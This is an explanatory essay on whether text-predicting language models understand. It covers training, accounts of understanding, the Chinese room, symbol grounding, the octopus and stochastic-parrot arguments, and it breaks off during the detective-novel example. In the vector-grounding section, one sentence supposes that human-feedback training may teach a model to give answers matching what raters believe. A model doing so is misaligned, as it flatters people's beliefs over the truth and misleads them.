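# Can an AI trained to predict text understand as humans do?

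## What a text predictor is, and what "understanding" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do software agents that write programs and search the web. Developers train a model by having it predict trillions of words of text, and it ends up with skills that go well beyond completing sentences. Computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether it understands what it reads and writes, and whether it does so as a person would. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use the word "understand" to mean several different things.

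### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens and turns each one into a number. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. A token need not mean anything by itself. Developers fix the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, before training starts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six openly documented models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for all but the smallest.

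The model itself is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) in layers. Modern language models share a network design, the transformer, that turns each token into a list of numbers and then, layer by layer, mixes in information from the rest of the text. The numbers for "bat" might at first carry features of both the animal and the sport, as Keller and Eisenmann explain, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. From the last layer the network computes one probability for each token in the vocabulary:

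P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A text predictor assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the tokens before it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which "be" might have the highest probability. The remaining probability is divided among all the other tokens in the vocabulary.

Training compares these probabilities with the token that comes next in a real text. The loss, which measures the error, is small if the model gave that token a high probability and large if it gave a low one. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody programs grammar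 or historical facts into the network. The adjustments strengthen whatever improves the predictions, whether that is a spelling rule, a fact about chemistry or a memorised passage.

A trained model writes one token at a time. It computes the probabilities for the next token, a separate procedure picks one, and the longer text becomes the input for the next round. The procedure may always pick the most likely token or may draw one at random according to the probabilities. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from any particular sample of it, such as one bland or foolish answer.

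### Pretraining and post-training

Training begins with a long stage called pretraining. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material, which took up most of the computing. It then trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text with the same objective. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but, as Millière and Buckner note, cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

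Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of requests with good responses, then on human rankings of its own responses. In its 2026 system card for the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports "substantial post-training" meant to produce an assistant that acts on the values in the company's published constitution.

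In 2025, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check became another standard kind of post-training. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it the new major stage of that year (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The model writes several answers to, say, a mathematics problem, and a checker scores them, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong. An algorithm then changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps the language fluent. The K2-Horizon team applied the method to search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, with the model acting in a sandbox, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. According to the *GPT-6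 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's models learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer, in which they try different strategies and correct mistakes.

Researchers dispute how much reinforcement learning adds. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it only makes a model more likely to do what it could already do after pretraining. Clay and colleagues tested this idea on a single problem from a 2025 mathematics competition, which a small model solved in about 4% of attempts. Training with a reward only for the right final answer raised this only to about 10%, because there were so few right answers to reinforce. When the reward gave partial credit for steps along the way, the rate rose to 92%, and the model combined fragments of reasoning into valid solutions that differed from the reference solution. When the researchers first trained a version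 of the model away from the answer, it never reached the answer under either reward. They trained and tested on the same single problem, with a reward designed for it. The results do show that reinforcement learning can build up a behaviour that was very rare in the starting model, but that much still depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

A model of 2026 still produces probabilities for the next token, one token at a time. After pretraining, these probabilities estimate how a text from the training data would continue. Reinforcement learning changes them so that they are high for tokens that tend to lead to a result the checker accepts, whether or not a person would have written those tokens. Most products also treat some of the output as commands to run a program or query a database, and feed the results back to the model. In such a loop, as Lin puts it, next-token prediction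 can implement a policy over actions. "It only predicts text" is then true of the mechanism but a poor description of the system. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring a trained model's limits from its training objective. Avoiding this fallacy does not show that the models understand. Showing that would require studying the trained models, with some idea of what to look for.

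### What a claim of understanding contains

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science, offers a way to make such claims precise. It starts from the form that every claim takes, "system S understands target T", and examines what each part stands for, without defending one theory of understanding.

S is less obvious than it looks. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels, each of which has a human counterpart.

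| Level | What counts as the system | Question about a machine | Question about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | A technique or architecture in general | Do transformer-based language models understand language? | Do human beings, as a species, understand language? |
| Trained system | One finished model with its weights frozen | Does GPT-4 understand English? | Do graduates of a certain language institute understand English? |
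| Embedded system | A trained model with access to tools, the internet or human guidance | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person prompts it step by step? | Do graduates with pencil and paper understand first-order logic? |
| Distributed system | The model and its helpers as one unit | Do GPT-4 and the person prompting it, together, understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

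Evidence about one level often doesn't apply to another. If a model gets a calculation right by running a program, that is evidence of what the embedded system can do, but little evidence of what the trained model can do alone. One model's failure is weak evidence about language models as a class.

T matters just as much. "Language" may mean the meanings of words, English syntax, or what a speaker intends to convey, and a system can do well on one of these and badly on another. Understanding a programming language may also differ in kind from understanding a person.

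On a model-based account, understanding depends on what a system has inside it, typically a world model, which is an internal representation that mirrors the structure of the thing understood and that the system uses. On an ability-based account, it depends on what the system can do, such as make predictions, solve problems or work out what would happen if things were different. A known weakness of the model-based account is that a system can have the inner structure without using it. Few people would say that someone who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation understands it, even if a scan found the law somehow encoded in their brain. The ability-based account has the known weakness that an ability covers more cases than any test can include, so somebody has to judge how far a finite list of successes extends.

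Some philosophers add a requirement about a system's history. Suppose an image classifier sorts a picture into "class 949". On this view, the classifier has classified the picture as strawberries because its training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. This requirement bears on how developers choose training data. Chen and colleagues observe that synthetic (machine-generated) data can improve a system's performance while weakening its causal link to the world. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data were synthetic.

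Others think understanding also requires conscious experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is," she means that the girl has not felt love, even if she can define the word. This requirement is hard to apply to a machine because there is no accepted way to measure experience.

### The look-up table and the equation

The choice of an account of understanding can reverse the verdict on whether a system understands, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Chen and colleagues show this with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. One is a look-up table of observed falls. The other computes the distance from Newtonian physics, d = 0.5 × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, the table gives the right answer 83% of the time and the equation 76%. The equation scores lower because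 it leaves out air friction. For a two-second fall, it gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 4 = 19.6 metres. A real object falls slightly less far, and the table can list the measured distance.

If understanding is just the score on the test, the table understands falling objects better. Few defenders of an ability-based account would judge by that score alone, since they also care about the ability to handle new cases. If the table has rows only for whole seconds, it has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while the equation gives 30.6 metres, so the equation does better when judged by generalisation.

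A model-based account ranks the equation above the table for a different reason, and would do so even if both scored the same on a test. The equation explicitly represents how distance depends on time, while the table's rows contain that relationship at best implicitly. On this account, the test score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and in this case it is misleading.

The table and the equation cannot be simply ranked by their histories. If the table's rows record actual measurements, it has a direct causal tie to objects falling through air, and one might grant it some understanding of those falls and no more. The equation's origin is unspecified, though its form suggests that measurements helped shape it, and it could be about something as broad as gravity. Conscious experience does not distinguish the two systems, but it might distinguish a Chinese speaker from the man in John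 Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone answers Chinese messages by following a rule book.

Language models are not literally look-up tables. A table with a row for every possible ten-token opening in K2-Horizon's vocabulary would need about 10⁵⁴ rows, and the largest of those models has about 379 billion weights. Millière and Buckner add that models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to do so is bounded and they also produce text found nowhere in their training data. The more serious doubt is that models might only interpolate, that is, succeed on cases close to their training examples. A table that averaged neighbouring rows would give about 32 metres for 2.5 seconds, which is nearly right, but it would have no basis for an answer at a time far beyond its last row. Whether language models are more like this table or more like the equation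 is largely an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one target to the next.

### Competence, degree and kind

Psychologists separate competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how well someone does on a particular test of it. The table's 83% is performance without much competence behind it. Language models can also score well this way if the test questions were in their training data, or if a superficial pattern in the questions happens to go with the right answers. Poor performance doesn't rule out competence either. A person who knows a language well may stumble when tired, and a model may fail a test because of a demand unrelated to the ability being tested. Inferring ability from a score also requires assumptions about who is taking the test. A good bar exam result suggests that a law student understands the law partly because of the study and experience that usually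 come with it, and a model with the same result has a different background.

Understanding also comes in degrees. On a model-based account, it is deeper if the internal model contains more basic principles. For example, Newton's laws of motion are more basic than Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which follow from them. On an ability-based account, it is deeper if the system succeeds over a wider range of cases. Differences in kind are differences in what the understanding consists of, and they are easy to confuse with differences in degree. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees the two to scale, as a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. The picture may have deepened the person's existing understanding, or it may have added another kind, perhaps one that a being without conscious experience could never have.

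Current authors differ on what separates machine understanding from human understanding. Lin argues that language models have functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but lack the embodied, experiential understanding that people have, which is a difference in kind. Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) combines the two core accounts. It holds that a system understands something if it has an adequate internal model of it, stable principles link the model to the real thing, and the model supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard but fall short of the scientific ideal, because their understanding is "fractured" and connects different cases only weakly.

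Whether a machine that performs as well as a person could still understand differently depends on what understanding is. If understanding is just ability, two systems that can do all the same things understand equally, with no further difference in kind. If it depends on inner structure, history or experience, a machine could match people on every test and still not understand as they do.

People take three main positions on whether language models understand. Some hold that predicting text is not understanding, because a system can master the patterns of language without any connection to what the words are about. Others hold that predicting text well requires understanding, because past a certain point a model can improve its predictions only by representing what the text describes. Still others hold that machines do understand, but that their understanding differs in kind from that of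 humans.

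## The view that predicting text is not understanding

The best-known arguments that a machine could use language well without understanding it date from 1980 to 1990, when programmers wrote the rules of most AI systems by hand. Around 2020, linguists made a similar case about systems that learn from text. Each argument concerns a different requirement for understanding: the physical powers of a brain, the right kind of internal processing, a connection between words and things, an intention to communicate, or a place in a human community. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that critics often combine such objections into the broad claim that models lack any understanding. The objections need separate answers, because a change in training can meet one requirement without meeting the others.

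### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle responded to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A person asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story never mentions this. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle rejected the claim, which he called "strong AI", that such a program literally understands the story.

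He imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but rules in English tell him how to match the symbols by their shapes and which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. "I still understand nothing," he writes. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

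1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. Therefore, running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle held that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs, since a person could follow any set of formal rules without knowing what the symbols stand for. In his view, a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but no semantics (nothing that makes the symbols about hamburgers). He later generalized this into what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls a "derivation from axioms": programs are purely syntactic, minds have semantic contents, and syntax is not enough for semantics, so programs are not enough for minds.

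Searle denied only that anything could understand solely because it runs a program, which is a narrower conclusion than many people suppose. He thought that machines can think, because brains are machines. He even granted that a digital computer can think, since people can themselves be described as running programs. To conclude that a language model in a data centre understands nothing, one must also accept his view that understanding depends on particular causal powers of the brain, and that computer chips lack them. Searle said that whether a different chemistry could produce understanding was an empirical question, as it is for photosynthesis.

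Researchers at Berkeley gave what Searle called the systems reply, that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Searle also rejected the suggestion that the man would then contain a subsystem that understands Chinese. He argued that the man's English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, a stomach might count as understanding too.

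Searle's answer assumes that if the man lacks something, so does everything inside him, which is doubtful. A laptop can emulate an old games console, and the emulated console can play games that the laptop's own operating system cannot. Similarly, the man's work might produce an understanding of Chinese that he has no access to. A defender of the systems reply can therefore reject the first premise, because whatever understands Chinese need not be the person who carries out the steps. This doesn't prove that anything in the room understands, but it means the man's ignorance doesn't settle the question.

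The picture of a man with a rule book also hides how much computation a language model does. If a model uses 100 billion weights to produce each token, a man doing one multiplication per second without stopping would need more than 3,000 years to produce one token. Searle would have been right to say that speed alone can't turn arithmetic into meaning. But his case against the systems reply relies heavily on his intuition that it is implausible for a man and some bits of paper to understand Chinese, and that intuition may be a poor guide to a much larger process.

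The robot reply, from Yale, proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and moving limbs. Searle answered that this concedes his main point, that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he knows neither fact and understands no more than before. The exchange matters again now that many language models accept images. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, an essay against Searle, argues that such a model "would know an apple if it met one on the street". Searle would answer that a photograph reaches the model as more numbers. But if Searle in the robot doesn't know where the symbols come from, that shows only that *he* doesn't know what they are about. If meaning depends partly on what reliably causes a symbol, a symbol that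 apples cause could be about apples even if he doesn't know it, just as a person can know what an apple is though no single neuron in their visual system does.

Researchers at Berkeley and MIT proposed simulating every nerve signal in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle imagined a man running this simulation with water pipes, opening a valve wherever a synapse should fire. He argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the form of the brain's activity without its causal powers, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

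However, a simulated calculator really adds, and a simulated chess player really plays chess. The dispute is about whether understanding is more like rain or more like chess. Searle replied that a computer can print "4" without any idea that it means four. But an accurate simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain would give the same answers as the speaker, so the biological property that Searle thought made the difference could not be detected from anything the speaker said. Searle did not identify this property or offer a way to detect it. Someone who thinks that understanding requires conscious experience may accept that, but if understanding is an ability, it is hard to see what the simulation would lack.

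### A machine that looks up every conversation

Searle asked whether a program can be enough for understanding. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asked whether good conversation can be enough for intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason. His test case was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.

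Block imagines a team that lists every conversation short enough to type in an hour in which one side always responds sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The judge types sentence A, and the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge replies with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin A, B, C, and so on. The machine would pass the test every time, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

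No one could build this machine by ordinary means. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's test takes 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. Changing the definition to exclude machines whose storage needs grow exponentially with the length of the test would add a condition about what happens inside the machine, and Block's point was that the inside matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. An hour of its conversation would reveal nothing wrong, so such a reply presumably needs a wider notion of behaviour than the Turing test uses.

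A language model cannot be Block's machine, because its memory is too small to hold a table of every ten-token opening, let alone every hour-long conversation. It has to produce almost all its answers by reusing and combining parts.

That doesn't rule out a smaller fake. Block also described a hybrid that combined a modest store of conversations with tricks like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot. ELIZA could turn "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping pronouns and adding a stock phrase. But Block wrote that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had designed it. Applied to language models, his argument leaves open whether the parts they reuse are general mechanisms or tricks, which conversation alone cannot show.

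### How words connect to things

If symbols get their meaning only from other symbols, it is hard to see how any of them could mean anything. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), compared this to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads to more Chinese characters, a "merry-go-round" that never stops at a meaning. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, but Harnad thought it impossible for someone learning a first language. The symbols in a computer program, like the words in a book, have meaning for the people who read them, but Harnad called this meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

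Harnad also proposed a solution, in which a person first forms copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. These copies are enough to tell one horse from another. To recognise a horse *as* a horse, the person must learn which features reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys, and can then attach a name to animals with those features. Harnad suggested that neural networks, which he did not count as symbol systems, could learn the features. Only a basic stock of words has to connect directly to perception, because other words can be defined from these. If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, "zebra" can be defined as a horse with stripes, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from that description.

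So Harnad accepted something close to the robot reply, which Searle rejected because he thought a camera would add nothing to a program's understanding. Harnad thought programs lacked the right connection between words and the senses, though he added that this connection could not guarantee meaning as a person experiences it. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) says that ChatGPT still lacks this direct sensorimotor grounding. He also says that nobody can honestly claim to be unsurprised by how much it can do, and conjectures that language at such a scale contains constraints that help make up for the missing grounding.

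One response is that meaning doesn't need this kind of connection. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend the theory that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, called its conceptual role. For example, nobody has seen a square root, but the term has its meaning because of how it relates to numbers and multiplication. A language model can learn many such relations from text.

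The Nonzero essay gives an example in which two numbers stand for an animal's deadliness and speed, with a tiger at (10, 10), a rattlesnake at (8, 3) and a scorpion at (5, 2). The rattlesnake is closer to the scorpion (a distance of about 3.2) than to the tiger (about 7.3). A language model learns during training to place words in a similar space with thousands of dimensions. According to the essay, Searle's rule book contained no such map, so his argument does not apply to language models. But Searle said that his argument covers any program, and the man in the room could calculate these distances too. The essay's argument can persuade only someone who already accepts that the right internal structure can amount to understanding, which Searle denied.

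Conceptual role explains a word like "square root" better than a word like "red". A map of relations also resembles a street plan without names. A reader can learn how all the streets connect and still not know which city it shows. A defender of Piantadosi and Hill can answer that a large enough plan would fit only one real city. That seems plausible for facts about geography or family relations, but it is harder to see how anyone could learn what red looks like from relations alone.

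A second response accepts that a connection to the world is required but denies that it must come through the senses. Language models compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols, so Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) what makes a vector about anything. They distinguish five things that people call grounding and argue that the important one is reference, the connection between an internal state and what it is about. For a state to refer to an object, they argue, it must carry information about that object, and the system must have acquired the state *because* it carries that information. Text carries information about the world because people wrote much of it in response to the world, and post-training on human feedback can favour internal states that help the model get facts right. They conclude that some text-trained models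 may refer to things, and that adding images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

This shows how grounding could occur without a camera, but human feedback is the least reliable part of the process. Raters reward answers that seem true to them, so a model may learn to give answers that match what raters believe. Training with a program that checks the answers avoids this problem, but such programs exist only for some subjects, like code and parts of mathematics.

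### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) put the problem in terms of language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers in the other's place. Its small talk is convincing, but when the speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

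They define linguistic meaning as the relation between a form (the words as written or spoken) and a communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to convey and usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system cannot learn this relation from examples of only one side of it, and a text predictor's training data contain only forms. A system trained only on form therefore has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

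Many people have written about bears and sticks, and current chatbots give sensible advice about them. Bender and Koller could reply that an octopus with more text would merely hide its ignorance better. That is a fair defence of an a priori argument, but it means that the bear example was never evidence for the argument, which depends entirely on its premises.

Piantadosi and Hill in effect reject the definition of meaning. Another reply disputes the claim that one side of a relation reveals nothing about the other. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that large amounts of text somehow mirror the world, so that learning the statistics of words also means learning something about what they describe. It concludes that language models already understand language in an elementary sense. How much of the world a system can recover from text is partly an empirical question, which researchers can study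 by looking for world models inside trained networks.

The claim that models have access only to form has weakened most since 2020. *Climbing towards NLU* applies the term "language model" only to systems trained solely to predict strings of text. Two of its examples illustrate what it says such a system lacks. In one, a model learns from a large amount of Java code but gets no information about what the programs do when they run. In the other, a model learns from text and, separately, from photographs without captions, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Developers now supply both missing connections by training models on images together with text, and by using reinforcement learning in which models write programs that a computer runs and tests. A model that searches the web or queries a database also receives results that depend on its own actions.

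These additions cover only part of what words are about. Photographs show what a dog looks like, but not what it smells like. They also connect the word "dog" to dogs, while Bender and Koller defined meaning as a connection to what speakers intend. Human feedback, which shows which of several answers a person preferred, is probably the closest thing to evidence about intentions in a model's training. This evidence is limited, but it goes beyond form. The octopus argument could still apply to a base model trained only on text, but it needs further premises to apply to most of the systems people use in 2026.

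### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues that was mostly about other dangers of ever larger models, including their environmental harm and the biases in text from the web. The paper describes a language model as stitching together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. Bender told the University of Washington's news service that the output seems coherent but has "no communicative intent".

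The parrot metaphor combines the claim that models only stitch together familiar sequences with the claim that they intend nothing. Researchers can test the first, which is about how models work, but the second is harder to test. A base model is trained only to match text, which gives little reason to ascribe a purpose to what it writes. Reinforcement learning trains a model to achieve particular results, such as a working program, and the model can change its approach when an attempt fails. Whether this amounts to intending something depends on what an intention is, but the comparison with a parrot fits such a model less well.

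In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) still holds that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, though more complex than ELIZA, are "only manipulating linguistic form". She says they seem to understand because people interpret text by asking what the author must have been trying to convey, given what the author and the audience know, rather than simply unpacking a meaning contained in the words. Readers do this automatically even when a machine produced the text, and end up "imagining a mind that isn't there". Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program but still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

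The description "only linguistic form" is out of date for models that also process photographs. But Bender's explanation of how people read does not depend on that description, and it gives a good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot understands during a conversation. It does not show that the impression is false, since people also imagine, correctly, a mind behind letters from friends.

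The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) describes a March 2025 debate between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. Bender argued that it is an extraordinary claim to say machines understand, and that nobody can check it properly if companies hide their training data. Bubeck agreed that benchmarks do not show understanding, and thought one can judge it only by questioning a system and seeing how deep its answers can go. Bender's point about data is strong, because an outsider who doesn't know what a model has read may be unable to tell a new answer from a remembered one.

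### Meaning as a shared practice

The Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An ant crawls across the sand and happens to leave a line that looks like Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has drawn Churchill, because it knows nothing about him. A model's sentence about Churchill, unlike the ant's line, is not a coincidence, because it depends on texts by people who knew who Churchill was. Putnam argued elsewhere that someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still refer to elms, because other speakers can tell them apart. Perhaps a language model can refer to things in the same way, but only if it counts as a member of the community that uses the words.

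Some philosophers draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein to deny that predicting text is understanding. In his later work, Wittgenstein held that words get their meaning from their use in shared activities, such as giving orders or telling jokes, which he called language games. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies this idea to language models and argues that a machine can produce sequences that match the rule of addition without *following* that rule. Following a rule requires belonging to a practice in which others can correct what one does and ask for reasons. On this view, no fact about an isolated system determines which continuation of a sequence would be correct.

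Fenoglio adds an idea from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Anyone who asserts something takes on a commitment, and other speakers keep track of what that person is committed to and entitled to say. People treat a model's sentences as assertions, but the model takes on no commitments. If a chatbot tells an engineer that a beam will hold two tonnes and the beam collapses, the engineer has to answer for it. Fenoglio says that this asymmetry holds however capable the model is. Evidence about behaviour could not overturn it, because it depends on the model's position among people rather than on its abilities.

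This may be a better account of responsibility than of understanding. A prisoner in solitary confinement can follow the plot of a novel while making no assertions about it and answering to nobody. Fenoglio could reply that the prisoner learned to read among other people and could return to them. But a language model also learned from people's writing, and people corrected it during post-training. Fenoglio answers that people set and enforce the standards, and the model does not hold anyone to account in return.

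The view also implies that a model could begin to understand without any change to the model itself. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system the required position. Suppose a law made an AI agent answerable for its assertions and allowed it to challenge other people's. If understanding depends on this position, the agent might begin to understand on the day the law took effect. This is a strange result for a theory of what it takes to understand a sentence. Fenoglio, however, is mainly concerned with where meaning and responsibility arise when people use models, and treats whether models understand as a secondary question.

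### Which arguments would cover future models

Some of these arguments would apply to any future model, while others concern how a model is trained. In the table, each argument is assumed to be sound.

| Argument | What it would cover | What would put a system outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese room | Any system that supposedly understands just because it runs a program | Physical causal powers like those Searle ascribes to brains |
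| Block's machine | Any inference from good conversation alone to intelligence | Evidence about how the system produces its answers |
| Symbol grounding | Systems whose symbols connect only to other symbols | A suitable connection between its basic words and the things they stand for |
| The octopus | Systems trained only on linguistic form | Training that connects words with things, results or people's intentions |
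| Shared practices | Any system that is not answerable to others, however capable | A change in its standing among people |

The Chinese room and the argument from shared practices apply however well a model performs, so someone who relies on them cannot cite a model's mistakes as support. The octopus argument and the symbol grounding argument depend on what a model learns from, so a critic has to apply them again to each new kind of system. A conclusion about the text-only models of 2020 may not hold for a model that has learned from images and from the results of its own actions.

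## The view that predicting text well requires understanding

Bender and Koller's octopus learned only from patterns in messages. Some AI researchers accept this as a fair picture of how language models begin, but conclude that such learning can lead to understanding. They argue that the patterns come from the world and people's minds, so a system can predict text really well only if it works out what produced them.

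Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made this argument in a conversation with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia in March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release. In Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he calls text "a projection of the world". He says that to compress the statistical correlations in text well, a network has to learn about the process that produced the text, including people's hopes, motivations and situations, even if it seems to learn only the correlations. In his view, the more accurately the network predicts text, the more precisely it represents that process. Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Sutskever at the University of Toronto, has made a similar argument in interviews.

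Sutskever mentioned early evidence from an OpenAI network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its artificial neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. Nobody had trained the network to judge reviews, but what a customer writes next depends on whether they liked the product. Models trained only on text also learned that red is more like orange than like blue. Sutskever didn't claim that text contains everything, and thought that models would learn more from images. But a person hears only one or two billion words in a lifetime, while a model can train on trillions and learn a good deal about colour from them.

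*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the argument to reasoning. In its example, a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks silently before answering, so the transcript omits the reasoning that the answer depends on. A model that could predict the professor's new answer the first time it appeared would have to be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. This is hard to deny on an ability-based account of understanding, but it leaves open whether training produces a model that can make such predictions.

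### What the loss formula guarantees

The argument has a mathematical basis in the loss. With logarithms to base 2, a model that gave probability q to the token that came next pays −log₂ q bits. Suppose that, after some opening, each possible next token x has a true probability p(x), and the model gives it the probability q(x). The model's expected loss is then

−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

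where

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

H(p) is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next token is even to someone who knows the true probabilities. D(p‖q) is the divergence between the true distribution and the model's. It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can lower the expected loss only by bringing the model's probabilities closer to the true ones.

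For example, suppose the entries in a weather diary end with "dry" on 75% of days and "wet" on the other 25%. The entropy is 0.81 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of 50% has an average loss of 1 bit, of which 0.19 bits is divergence. If each entry begins with a barometer reading, the true probabilities vary with the reading, and a model that doesn't use it has a higher loss than necessary. The loss is therefore lower for models that use whatever the text reveals about its causes.

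However, the formula depends only on the model's outputs, so two models that give the same probabilities have the same loss, whatever goes on inside them. Even an impossibly large table listing the right probabilities for every opening could reach the minimum. The argument therefore also needs the premise that networks are too small to store such a table and must find regularities that cover many cases. That premise is true, but habits of style are also regularities, and using them to predict text requires no knowledge of the weather.

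### The price of a culprit's name

Sutskever gives the example of a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal. The model has to predict the next word, which is the name, and a reader who has understood the clues will do this better than one who hasn't.

Suppose a detective novel has ten suspects and each name is one token. A model that can't identify the culprit gives each suspect 10%, so its loss on the culprit's name is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. A model that has put the clues together and gives the culprit 90% has a loss of −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits. Understanding the plot lowers the loss on that token by 3.17 bits, but if the novel is 100,000 tokens long, it lowers the average loss by only about 0.00003 bits per token.

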